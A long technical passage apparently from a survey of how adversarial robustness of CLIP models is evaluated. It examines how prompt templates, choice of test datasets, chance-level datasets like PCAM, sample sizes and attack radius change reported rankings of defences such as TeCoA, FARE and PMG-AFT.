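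In Li and colleagues' tests, an attacker who guesses one of the three ordinary templates loses at most 0.29 points when the user has chosen another. Keeping an ordinary template secret therefore gives almost no protection, and the paper's conclusion that an attacker needs the user's prompt to build a strong attack goes further than these results support.

Using one fixed attack wording for every classifier also distorts comparisons. When each classifier is attacked with its own wording, "this is a photo of a" beats random letters by 2.08 points. When "a photo of a" generates all the attacks, the lead shrinks to 0.83 points, because those attacks are better matched to the ordinary template than to the random letters. Under the same fixed attack, a defence with unusual prompts would look better than it should next to a classifier with the standard template.

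### Attacks through richer descriptions

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, looked at wordings that differ much more. They used PGD on ImageNet images of six kinds of animal to lower each image's similarity to a single template sentence for its correct class, then compared the attacked and clean images using three similarity scores.

- Under the template itself, the attack lowered the similarity for 100% of the images.
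- Under CuPL, which uses descriptions written by a language model ("A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill"), it lowered the similarity for 64.8%.
- Under WCA, which compares such descriptions with separate patches of the image, it lowered the similarity for 28.6%.

For the remaining images, the similarity to the correct class went up after the attack, but CLIP may still have misclassified them. For example, an image's similarity to "platypus" can rise by 0.01 while its similarity to "beaver" rises by 0.05. WCA also changes how CLIP processes the image, so CuPL is the cleaner test of wording alone. The experiment shows that an attack can fit one sentence closely, but it doesn't measure how much less an attack reduces accuracy when the attacker uses the wrong sentence, which Li and colleagues did measure.

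Zhang and colleagues responded with a semantic-ensemble attack. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, and a filter keeps the five whose embeddings lie closest to that of the bare class name, in order to remove invented details. The attack then looks for the change δ, within the radius, that minimises

(1/5) Σ cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(t_m)), summed over the five descriptions t_m of the correct class.

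Since the image embedding is the same in every term, this amounts to pushing the image away from one averaged class vector. The formula contains no wrong classes, so the attack doesn't push the image toward any particular one. Zhang and colleagues use it to make training images for SAFT (Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-Tuning) and test the finished models with standard attacks. SAFT-L, the version that uses CuPL's descriptions, has the same loss as the attention-based method TGA-ZSR, so TGA-ZSR is the natural baseline. Both models were trained on TinyImageNet, and the averages cover 15 other datasets at 1/255.

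| Attack | TGA-ZSR | SAFT-L | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-100 | 31.50% | 35.35% | 3.85 |
| CW | 29.94% | 37.45% | 7.51 |
| AutoAttack | 28.89% | 30.06% | 1.17 |

CW broke fewer images than PGD-100 for SAFT-L, so SAFT-L's 7.51-point lead under CW mostly reflects a weak attack. AutoAttack gives the tightest bound for both models, and SAFT-L's lead under it is small. SAFT-L's average under PGD-100 had a standard deviation of 1.04 points over three runs.

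It isn't clear that the richer wording produced even this gain. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of descriptions from one to ten, and the results follow no trend. Averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, robust accuracy under PGD-100 was 50.45% with one description, 44.15% with three, 53.19% with five and 45.53% with ten. Four of the ten settings did worse than the baseline, TGA-ZSR, which scored 46.78%. They chose five descriptions because that gave the best balance on these three datasets and TinyImageNet, but the first three also count towards the main average.

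Another test used 13 templates, including the training template, "This is a photo of a {label}". On the same three datasets, SAFT-L's robust accuracy was 53.19% with the training template and averaged 52.03% over the other 12. TGA-ZSR, which trained on attacks through a single template, fell from 46.78% to 45.68%. Both lost just over one point, so SAFT-L was more robust but no less sensitive to wording. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker's template changed along with the prediction template. If it stayed the same, the attacks didn't match the 12 new templates, and the scores for those templates are probably too high.

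### Learned prompts and hidden prompts

Defenders can also train the wording. Li and colleagues' Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT) freezes both of CLIP's encoders and replaces "a photo of a" with one or more vectors of 512 numbers, each of which takes the place of a word. Training adjusts these vectors so that CLIP classifies attacked images correctly.

Li and colleagues compared ways of making the attacked images used in training. Making the images once through the fixed template "a photo of a" takes less computation, because they can be reused, but training on them gave much worse results than training on images made through the current learned prompt. A prompt trained only on attacks made through another wording defends poorly against attacks made through its own.

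The APT paper also evaluates its method with the attacker using the learned prompt. It reports that APT kept its advantage on images attacked through other prompts, and against CW and AutoAttack. Testing other prompts is a useful check for gradient masking, because if gradients were masked, an attack through an ordinary template could be stronger than one through the learned prompt.

A text-only defence leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the attacker can push the image embedding as far as before, and the defender can only move the boundaries between classes. In undefended CLIP, small pixel changes shift the embedding so far that moving the boundaries doesn't help much. Li and colleagues found that APT could not effectively protect undefended CLIP, so they applied it to an encoder already trained with TeCoA.

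This matters for defences that rely on a secret prompt. *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, proposes AdvPT, which trains text prompts to match the embeddings of attacked images. According to Xing and colleagues, AdvPT assumes that the attacker has the model but not the user's prompts. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that such a defence would give undefended CLIP little protection if the attacker knew the prompts. This is an inference from a related method, because Li and colleagues did not test AdvPT.

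The six-wording experiment roughly shows how much hiding the prompt helps when the encoder is hardened. When the user's prompt was a string of random letters, accuracy was 8.53% against an attacker who knew the prompt and about 9.7% against one who used an ordinary template. Hiding even this nonsense prompt added only about 1.2 points, though a learned prompt could lie further from ordinary wording than random letters do, so hiding one might help more. An attacker can also push the embedding as far as possible from its original position without using text, as FARE does in training.

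Newer prompt defences assume a stronger attacker. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has full access to the prompts, the added network parts and the encoders. The paper's method, CLBP, feeds learned vectors into the image encoder, adjusts the text prompt for each image, and combines the predictions for 32 randomly altered copies of the image. On ImageNet it scored 65.96% on clean images and 58.42% under PGD-10 at 1/255. Under the same attack, four earlier prompt-based defences scored between 13.62% and 22.40%.

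CLBP also changes how the image encoder processes an image, so the limit on text-only defences doesn't apply to it. But its class vectors depend on the image, so an attacker who computes them only once, from the clean image, has the wrong ones once the pixels change. An attack designed for CLBP has to recompute them at every step and account for the random alterations. Ten PGD steps are a weak test of such a system, so 58.42% may be well above its true robust accuracy.

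### Template effects next to claimed gains

Switching templates changes scores by as much as many published improvements do. The first two rows of the table compare one model's best and worst results across the 13 templates, separately for clean and robust accuracy. The other rows show the gain from changing the prompt or the method. The radius is 4/255 for the TeCoA rows and 1/255 for the others, and all robust figures come from PGD-100.

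| Comparison | Datasets | Clean accuracy (points) | Robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGA-ZSR, best template against worst | 3 | 4.64 | 3.20 |
| SAFT-L, best template against worst | 3 | 3.85 | 3.40 |
| TeCoA, hand-written prompts for each dataset instead of the default | 10 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| TeCoA, APT's learned prompt instead of the default | 10 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| SAFT-L instead of TGA-ZSR | 15 | +0.69 | +3.85 |

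Some of these differences come from ordinary templates. TGA-ZSR's average clean accuracy is 78.67% with "This is a photo of a {label}" and 74.03% with "a photo of my {label}". On CIFAR-100, the same change lowers it from 57.20% to 50.97%.

An average can also hide opposite effects. In the tests by Li and colleagues, hand-written prompts raised TeCoA's clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 16.4% to 20.3% but lowered its robust accuracy from 11.0% to 9.2%. On DTD, a set of photographs of textures, they raised both accuracies.

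APT's gains over hand-written prompts are much smaller when its prompt isn't trained on the target dataset. Li and colleagues report that one learned word raises clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points over hand-written prompts at 4/255, but they trained that word on labelled images from each target dataset. When they trained the prompt on ImageNet and used it on other datasets, as in a zero-shot test, clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher than with TeCoA's default wording and only 0.2 points higher than with hand-written prompts. Robust accuracy rose by about 1.7 points over the default wording, while hand-written prompts left it almost unchanged. OxfordPets, where robust accuracy rose from 14.6% to 21.9%, accounted for more than 0.7 of those points.

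Comparisons are more reliable when both models use the same template. Across the 13 templates, SAFT-L's robust lead over TGA-ZSR under PGD-100 stayed between 4.76 and 6.96 points, so the choice of template doesn't explain it. Its clean lead ranged from −0.72 to +1.18 points, so which model was more accurate on clean images depended on the template. FARE4's clean lead over TeCoA4 was much larger, at 6.9 points, and Schlarmann and colleagues measured both models with the same set of templates. A lead of one or two points means little if the baseline's score comes from a paper that used a different template.

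## What the test datasets contribute to the score

Most papers summarise a defence by its average robust accuracy over a suite of test datasets. That average depends on which datasets are used and how many images are taken from each, even when the model, the attack and the wording of the classes stay the same.

### Which datasets go into the average

Mao and colleagues tested TeCoA on ImageNet and 15 other datasets, and later papers modeled their suites on this one. Yu and colleagues write that their 15 datasets follow TeCoA and PMG-AFT, and Xing and colleagues say that their 16 follow earlier work. But the suites differ. Wang and colleagues include TinyImageNet, the dataset on which they fine-tuned PMG-AFT, while Xing and colleagues use Country211 instead. *Robust CLIP* adds ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-S, which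 contains sketches of them.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model on attacked images from the start and tested it on ImageNet, five related datasets and more distant ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, propose DAFT, which combines FARE's loss with a loss on image captions. They say they keep FARE's settings, but they average over 11 datasets instead of 13.

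Nine datasets appear in all five of these later suites: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech101, StanfordCars (car models), FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models), Flowers102 (flower species), OxfordPets (breeds of cat and dog), DTD and EuroSAT.

| Suite | Datasets | Besides the nine shared ones |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | ImageNet and 15 others | The pattern for the next two suites |
| PMG-AFT | 16 | TinyImageNet, ImageNet, STL-10, Caltech256, Food101, SUN397, PCAM |
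| TTC | 16 | Country211, ImageNet, STL-10, Caltech256, Food101, SUN397, PCAM |
| FARE | 13 | STL-10, PCAM, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-S (ImageNet reported separately) |
| Double Visual Defense | 15, with no average | ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-S, ObjectNet |
| DAFT | 11 | STL-10, ImageNet-R |

*TIMA* (2024), which describes another fine-tuning method, uses a different set of 14 datasets. It names 12 of them, and PCAM and EuroSAT are not among those 12.

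The PMG-AFT and TTC suites each have 16 datasets and share 15 of them. The remaining dataset is TinyImageNet in PMG-AFT and Country211 in TTC. Undefended CLIP classified 56.03% of clean TinyImageNet images correctly in Wang and colleagues' test and 15.25% of clean Country211 images in Su and Balogh's. Replacing TinyImageNet with Country211 therefore lowers CLIP's average clean accuracy by about 2.5 points.

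A few datasets can also supply much of a method's lead. Under PGD-10, PMG-AFT's average lead over TeCoA is 5.13 points when recalculated from the individual scores (the printed averages give 4.99). Almost half of that lead comes from CIFAR-10, where PMG-AFT is ahead by 26.17 points, and CIFAR-100, where it is ahead by 13.87. Without these two datasets, the average lead is 3.01 points. Their images are unusually blurred because Wang and colleagues enlarged them from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels for CLIP.

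### PCAM, where guessing scores 50%

PCAM contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, which the classifier labels as showing a tumour or not. The two classes are about equally common, so a model that predicts the same class for every image scores about 50%. No attack can lower that score, because the prediction doesn't depend on the image.

In *Robust CLIP*, FARE4 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, at both 2/255 and 4/255. A model that gave every image the same answer would also score 50.2% under attack if 502 of the 1,000 attacked images belonged to that class. Undefended CLIP scores only 52.0% on the clean images, so there was little ability to preserve. TeCoA4 also scores 50.0% on clean images but falls to 48.8% at 2/255 and 44.0% at 4/255, so at least some of its answers still depend on the image. FARE4 therefore scores 6.2 points higher than TeCoA4 at 4/255,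 apparently because its answers depend less on the images.

FARE4's 6.2-point lead on PCAM adds 0.48 points to its average over 13 datasets, which is nearly all of its published 0.5-point lead over TeCoA4 at 4/255. Without PCAM, FARE4 averages 30.98% and TeCoA4 averages 30.92%. The table shows FARE4's lead in robust accuracy, in points, for several choices of datasets. These figures are calculated from the scores published in *Robust CLIP*, which doesn't report them.

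| Datasets in the average | Lead at 2/255 | Lead at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 3.55 | 0.53 |
| Without PCAM | 3.73 | 0.06 |
| Without PCAM and EuroSAT | 3.64 | −0.35 |
| Without ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | 4.11 | 1.05 |

FARE4 leads at 2/255 whichever datasets go into the average. At 4/255 the two models are practically tied, and leaving out one or two datasets could put either ahead. FARE4 is still the better model overall, because it is much more accurate on clean images.

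EuroSAT could also be left out because neither FARE4 nor TeCoA4 recognises its satellite images under attack. At 4/255, FARE4 scores 11.1% and TeCoA4 6.6%. FARE4 leads by 4.5 points, but guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%. Both models also do poorly on clean images, where FARE4 classifies 18.3% correctly and TeCoA4 22.5%, compared with 62.6% for undefended CLIP.

The attack on PCAM was also weaker than the attack on the other datasets, because Schlarmann and colleagues could not use the DLR loss with only two classes and ran only the cross-entropy attack. A score near 50% can therefore mean that the model always gives the same answer or that the attack failed. In Wang and colleagues' results, TeCoA scored 53.68% on PCAM under PGD-10 and PMG-AFT scored 57.64%. The clean accuracies printed for both models are misprints, but the averages imply values of about 54.2% and 57.7%.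 PGD-10 therefore barely lowered accuracy, as would happen if the models ignored the images. Under AutoAttack the scores fell to 15.26% and 17.84%, so the models did respond to the images, and PGD-10 was too weak to change their answers.

No such second test exists for FARE4 on PCAM. A gradient-free attack such as Square would help, as would counting how often the model chooses each class. If FARE4 predicts the same class for nearly every clean image, its score does not measure robustness.

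A simple correction for guessing is to rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

Correcting for chance lowers FARE4's score from 50.2% to 0.4% on PCAM, which has two classes, but only from 74.4% to 71.6% on STL-10, which has ten. None of the suites above makes this correction.

### Test categories that the training data already covered

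Researchers call a test dataset zero-shot if they didn't fine-tune on it, but some of these datasets have a lot in common with ImageNet. The ten categories of STL-10, such as dogs, ships and lorries, are mostly broader versions of ImageNet categories, and its pictures were selected from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has almost the same ten categories as STL-10. The categories in OxfordPets are cat and dog breeds, and more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds.

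All the categories in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S are also ImageNet categories. TeCoA's loss trains the image encoder on sentences for these categories, so for TeCoA only the style of the pictures is new. FARE's loss uses no sentences. Leaving out both datasets doubles FARE4's lead at 4/255, as the table above shows.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune on TinyImageNet and count ImageNet among their 15 zero-shot datasets. All 200 TinyImageNet categories come from ImageNet's 1,000, so the model has already been trained on a fifth of the categories in the ImageNet test. Wang and colleagues do point out that the test on TinyImageNet itself is not strictly zero-shot.

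ImageNet hardly covers some of the other datasets. It has a few general types of car, such as convertibles, but not the makes and models in StanfordCars. It has only a few kinds of flower and no satellite images sorted by land use. The table gives accuracies from *Robust CLIP*, in which TeCoA4 and FARE4 were both fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA4, clean | FARE4, clean | TeCoA4, 4/255 | FARE4, 4/255 |
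|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| Caltech101 | 83.3% | 78.4% | 84.7% | 60.9% | 64.1% |
| OxfordPets | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| Flowers102 | 79.2% | 38.4% | 58.1% | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| StanfordCars | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |

TeCoA4 loses about 40 points of clean accuracy on each of the three distant datasets, but only 5 to 17 on the three closer ones. Its robust accuracy is below 13% on all the distant datasets and above 50% on all the closer ones, so an average over all six would not represent either group.

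The groups differ in how similar their classes are, as well as in their overlap with ImageNet. Telling a ship from a dog is easier than telling two car models apart, because the sentences for similar cars have similar embeddings, so a smaller shift in the image embedding can change the prediction. OxfordPets is a useful check because telling breeds apart is also a fine distinction, but ImageNet includes dog breeds. TeCoA4 keeps 55.2% accuracy on OxfordPets at 4/255, against 12.4% on Flowers102, which suggests that this overlap helped. But undefended CLIP is also better at breeds than at flowers, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

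Changing the fine-tuning data tests this more directly. The DAFT paper retrained TeCoA and FARE on MS-COCO, which labels dogs and cats but no breeds. Both the DAFT paper and *Robust CLIP* used the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a training radius of 4/255 and ten PGD steps. On OxfordPets at 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy was 14.8% after training on MS-COCO, 40 points lower than after training on ImageNet. FARE's was 26.4%, 24 points lower. On the 11 datasets the two papers share, FARE's average lead over TeCoA was 0.4 points after training on ImageNet and 5.1 points after MS-COCO.

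This fits the idea that TeCoA's results depend on labels that overlap with the test categories. However, MS-COCO also has far fewer images than ImageNet, and its photographs usually show several kinds of object, so a single category name describes each one poorly. That would hurt TeCoA, which needs the label, more than FARE, which doesn't. Both methods also lost most of their robustness on Flowers102, which neither training set covers well, so something other than overlap must explain part of the drop.

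The choice of fine-tuning data can matter as much as the choice of method. When Wang and colleagues trained PMG-AFT on CIFAR-100 instead of TinyImageNet, its average robust accuracy on the same 16 datasets fell from 31.95% to 26.06%. That 5.89-point drop is larger than PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA, which was 4.99 points with one training set and 4.71 with the other. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that methods designed on TinyImageNet, whose images are only 64 × 64 pixels, do worse when researchers apply the same setup to ImageNet.

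### Signs of overfitting to ImageNet

A model overfits when it adapts to peculiarities of its training data that don't carry over to other data. Xing and colleagues see evidence of overfitting in fine-tuned models that beat the original CLIP on clean images from the fine-tuning dataset but do worse elsewhere. In *Robust CLIP*, for example, TeCoA2 scores 80.2% on clean ImageNet images, compared with 74.9% for undefended CLIP, but only 50.1% on StanfordCars, compared with 77.9%.

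Wang, Xie and colleagues looked for overfitting with a wider set of datasets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. ImageNet-A contains photographs of ImageNet categories that researchers selected because an ordinary classifier got them wrong. ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) added both datasets, along with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, to its tests to measure how well the robustness of its baselines, which were fine-tuned on ImageNet, carried over to other kinds of image.

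In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues trained ΔCLIP on attacked images throughout, with no short fine-tuning stage on ImageNet. The training data came from DataComp-1B, a collection of images and texts from the web. Training ran through about 5.8 billion samples in three stages with growing image sizes, and the text encoder stayed frozen. They tested each model on 1,000 random images per dataset at 4/255, using 100 steps of APGD with cross-entropy and 100 with the DLR loss.

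| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA4, clean | FARE4, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA4, 4/255 | FARE4, 4/255 | ΔCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5% | 74.9% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 46.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 68.9% | 39.6% | 43.9% | 63.3% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 42.9% |
| StanfordCars | 77.9% | 37.8% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
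| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

TeCoA4 seems to have kept almost all of CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet, but it loses 51 points on ImageNet-A, whose categories come from the same list. The category sentences can't be the cause of this loss, because TeCoA trained on them. The model must have adapted to the kind of photograph in ImageNet, so a dataset can share all its categories with the training data and still reveal a large loss.

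Wang, Xie and colleagues hypothesise that the losses come from severe overfitting to ImageNet, caused by the lack of variety in the fine-tuning data. The drops from CLIP to TeCoA4 and FARE4 support this well, because both models started from the same CLIP. The comparison with ΔCLIP is weaker evidence, because ΔCLIP is a larger network (ViT-H/14), takes larger images (336 × 336 pixels), was trained at a radius of up to 8/255 and learned from different images. An undefended CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, another web collection, scores 89.6% on clean StanfordCars images, so much of ΔCLIP's advantage in recognising cars probably comes from its web data, not from training against attacks.

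ΔCLIP also has this problem on EuroSAT. Its clean accuracy there is 25 points below CLIP's, and its accuracy under attack, 5.0%, is lower than FARE4's. ΔCLIP was trained on web images, which should have prevented this if overfitting to ImageNet were the only cause.

*Double Visual Defense* reports no overall average, which makes its results harder to quote but avoids the choice of how to weight each dataset. Six of its 15 classification datasets are ImageNet or closely related to it, so an average would depend heavily on how well each model handles ImageNet's categories.

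### How many images are enough

Attacks are expensive, so testers usually attack a sample. If a model classifies a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 images is 1.6 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%, 0.9 near 10% and 0.4 near 2%. Accuracy on the whole dataset is within two standard errors of the measured value about 95% of the time, so a measured 50% could mean a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 53%.

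Averaging over the datasets reduces the sampling error. With 1,000 images from each of 13 datasets, FARE4's average at 4/255 has a standard error of about 0.36 points. If the testers had drawn separate images for TeCoA4, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as FARE4's lead over TeCoA4.

Testers normally attack the same images for every model, though, and then this calculation is too pessimistic. An image that both models get right, or both get wrong, tells the tester nothing about which model is better. Only the images on which they disagree matter. If model A alone is right on b images and model B alone on c, then A leads by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

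√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose classifier A is right on 350 of 1,000 images and classifier B on 320. If the two results are treated as coming from separate samples, A's 3-point lead has a standard error of 2.1 points and could easily be due to chance. The table shows the case where both classifiers are tested on the same images.

| Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Lead | Standard error |
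|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | 20 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 | 150 | 120 | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

The lead is almost four times its standard error in the first row but less than twice in the second. Both rows have the same accuracies, so a reader who sees only those can't tell which case applies. Testers could fix this by publishing b and c, or a list of which images each model got right.

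A paired test only shows whether one model is better on the datasets tested. To estimate whether the lead would carry over to other datasets, a reader can treat the 13 per-dataset differences between FARE4 and TeCoA4 in *Robust CLIP* as the sample. At 2/255, FARE4 beats TeCoA4 on 11 of the 13 datasets, and its average lead of 3.55 points has a standard error of about 1.0. At 4/255, it wins on eight, two of them by only 0.1 points, and its average lead of 0.53 points has a standard error of about 0.9. These standard errors are rough because the datasets were not chosen at random, but they agree with the result of leaving out PCAM.

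### Two measurements of the same models

*Double Visual Defense* and *Robust CLIP* tested what appear to be the same four networks (TeCoA2, FARE2, TeCoA4 and FARE4) at the same radius, so their results give a rough check on sampling error. *Double Visual Defense* warns that the results are not directly comparable because the two papers used different random samples of images.

On ImageNet, the two papers' scores at 4/255 differ by 0.8 to 2.1 points, about as much as two separate samples of 1,000 images should. As a result, TeCoA4 leads FARE4 by 11.0 points in one paper and by 7.1 in the other. But on nine other datasets, none of the 36 pairs of scores differs by more than 0.9 points, and most differ by 0.2 or less. Independent samples would often differ by two points or more on datasets such as Caltech101 and OxfordPets. The two papers therefore probably used the same or nearly the same images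 for these nine datasets, despite the warning, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the scores.

On CIFAR-10, all four models score 7 to 14 points lower in *Double Visual Defense* than in *Robust CLIP*. FARE2, for example, scores 12.1%, compared with 25.9% in *Robust CLIP*. Sampling can't explain gaps this large. The likeliest explanation is a difference in image size during the attack, but this isn't established because *Double Visual Defense* doesn't give the size it used. *Robust CLIP* attacks CIFAR images at their original size, where the attacker controls only 3,072 values. If *Double Visual Defense* enlarged the images first, the attacker controlled at least 150,528 values and could make much finer changes. The choice of image size is easy to overlook in a table because both papers label the attack 4/255.

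### Signs of small samples in PMG-AFT's tables

Wang and colleagues give no sample size for their tests of PMG-AFT, but it may be possible to infer one from the printed scores. As described earlier, the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 512. The same is true for OxfordPets, FGVC Aircraft and TinyImageNet. In the PGD-10 table, all 36 entries for these six datasets (six models on each) match a multiple of 1/512 to two decimal places, which a random percentage would do less than one time in ten. The FGVC Aircraft scores also match multiples of 1/256.

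The most likely reason is that the testers stopped after one or two batches of 256 images on these datasets. Scores on SUN397, Food101 and ImageNet don't fit the pattern, so those tests probably used more images. This is an inference from the scores alone, and checking it would require the evaluation code.

If the scores come from samples of only a few hundred images, some of the differences in the table amount to a few images. On FGVC Aircraft, TeCoA scores 3.13% and PMG-AFT 3.91%, which would be 8 and 10 correct answers out of 256. On OxfordPets, PMG-AFT's lead of 5.46 points would be 28 images out of 512. A small sample may also be unrepresentative. If a dataset lists its images by category and the tester takes the first 256 without shuffling, the sample may cover only a few categories, and the formula for the standard error no longer applies.

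Even with larger samples, a single dataset can skew a comparison. With 1,000 images from each of 11 datasets, DAFT leads FARE by 1.2 points at 2/255 and by 1.4 at 4/255. At 2/255, nearly half of the lead comes from EuroSAT, where DAFT scores 9.9% and FARE 3.7%, both below chance. Without EuroSAT, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points. At 4/255, leaving out EuroSAT instead raises the lead to 1.8 points.

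FARE's score on EuroSAT also rises from 3.7% at 2/255 to 6.8% at 4/255. If the two tests used the same images, the attack at 4/255 was too weak.

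## How averages show or hide the cost of robustness

Papers usually report the loss in clean accuracy that comes with robustness as the difference between two averages. That difference depends on whether the averages include the dataset used for fine-tuning. Whether the gain in robustness justifies the loss depends on the radius at which the testers measured the gain and on how they weigh the two.

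### The training dataset in the average

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ImageNet. One of these models, TeCoA2, was more accurate than undefended CLIP on clean ImageNet images but less accurate on average on the 13 other test datasets. The losses below are in points of clean accuracy, calculated from the individual scores in *Robust CLIP*.

| Model | Change on ImageNet | Average loss on the other 13 | Average loss on all 14 |
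|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA2 | +5.3 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| FARE2 | −0.7 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| TeCoA4 | +0.3 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| FARE4 | −4.5 | 11.8 | 11.3 |

Including ImageNet in the average makes the drop in clean accuracy look 0.4 to 1.4 points smaller for all four models. The effect is small because ImageNet is one of 14 datasets.

*Robust CLIP* mixes the two conventions in its averages. Its zero-shot average for undefended CLIP, 73.1%, matches the mean of all 14 datasets, but its averages for the fine-tuned models leave out ImageNet. Undefended CLIP's mean on the 13 zero-shot datasets is 72.9%, so subtracting the printed averages overstates each fine-tuned model's loss by about 0.1 points. The difference is negligible here, but it shows why a paper should list the datasets behind an average and not just call it "zero-shot".

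When two models are close, including the training dataset in the average can change which one scores higher. At 4/255, FARE4 leads TeCoA4 by an average of 0.5 points on the 13 zero-shot datasets. But on ImageNet, the training dataset, TeCoA4 scores 44.3% and FARE4 scores 33.3%, so TeCoA4 leads by 0.3 points when all 14 datasets are averaged.

The same reversal occurs in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, which proposes AdvFLYP. This method continues to train CLIP on web images paired with their captions, as in its original training, but attacks the images. It therefore does not favour ImageNet. The paper compares AdvFLYP with a PMG-AFT model fine-tuned on ImageNet, and averages the results over four ImageNet variants (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-S and ObjectNet).

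| Average over | PMG-AFT, clean | AdvFLYP, clean | PMG-AFT, robust at 1/255 | AdvFLYP, robust at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four variants | 32.66% | 33.29% | 19.66% | 20.64% |
| The four variants and ImageNet | 38.48% | 37.12% | 23.61% | 22.74% |

AdvFLYP leads on both measures when the average excludes ImageNet, and PMG-AFT leads on both when it includes ImageNet. Excluding ImageNet is the right choice for testing how well robustness carries over to new kinds of images, but the leads are about one point either way.

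Cui and colleagues include ImageNet, the dataset they used for fine-tuning, in their 16-dataset average. Their method, TRAG, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 61.89% to 71.16%. It lowered average clean accuracy by 6.0 points across all 16 datasets and by 7.0 points without ImageNet. TRAG still has the best averages without ImageNet, but its lead over the next best method shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7 points in clean accuracy and from 1.5 to 1.0 points in robust accuracy.

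Including the training dataset in an average doesn't always favour the new method. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that PMG-AFT improves robust accuracy by 4.99 points on 15 zero-shot datasets, but that figure is the difference between averages over 16 datasets, including the training dataset, TinyImageNet. TeCoA scores higher than PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet, 19.33% to 14.84%. On the 15 zero-shot datasets alone, the individual scores give PMG-AFT an average lead of 5.78 points.

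Fine-tuning may not even raise a model's clean accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning. TeCoA raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 57.64% to 70.86% in tests by Xing and colleagues, but lowered it from 56.03% to 48.83% in tests by Wang and colleagues.

### The radius decides the winner

*Robust CLIP* compares FARE and TeCoA twice with both methods trained at the same small radius, once using ViT-L/14 networks fine-tuned at 2/255 and once using ViT-B/32 networks fine-tuned at 1/255.

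| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE2, ViT-L/14 | 67.0% | not reported | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA2, ViT-L/14 | 60.0% | not reported | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE trained at 1/255, ViT-B/32 | 60.5% | 38.0% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| TeCoA trained at 1/255, ViT-B/32 | 53.1% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 9.6% |

In both pairs, FARE is about seven points more accurate on clean images, the two methods are about equal at the training radius, and TeCoA is more than six points ahead at 4/255. A paper that tested only at the training radius could claim that FARE gives the same robustness and loses much less clean accuracy, while one that tested only at 4/255 could report that TeCoA2 is about a third more robust than FARE2.

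Clean accuracy is robust accuracy at radius zero, so each row of the table gives points on a curve that starts at the clean score and falls as the radius grows. If we join the measured points with straight lines, the ViT-L/14 curves cross at about 1.9/255 and the ViT-B/32 curves at about 0.97/255. Both crossings are just below the training radius, but two pairs of curves are too few to establish a rule.

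Raising the test radius has a different effect if researchers also retrain the models. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a separate ViT-B/32 model at each radius and tested it at that radius. FARE led TeCoA by 0.23 points at 1/255 and by 3.93 at 4/255. PMG-AFT fell from third of seven methods at 1/255 to sixth at 4/255, while TGA-ZSR rose from last to third. These rankings compare training methods, so a user who wants to download one model needs the table above, which compares finished models.

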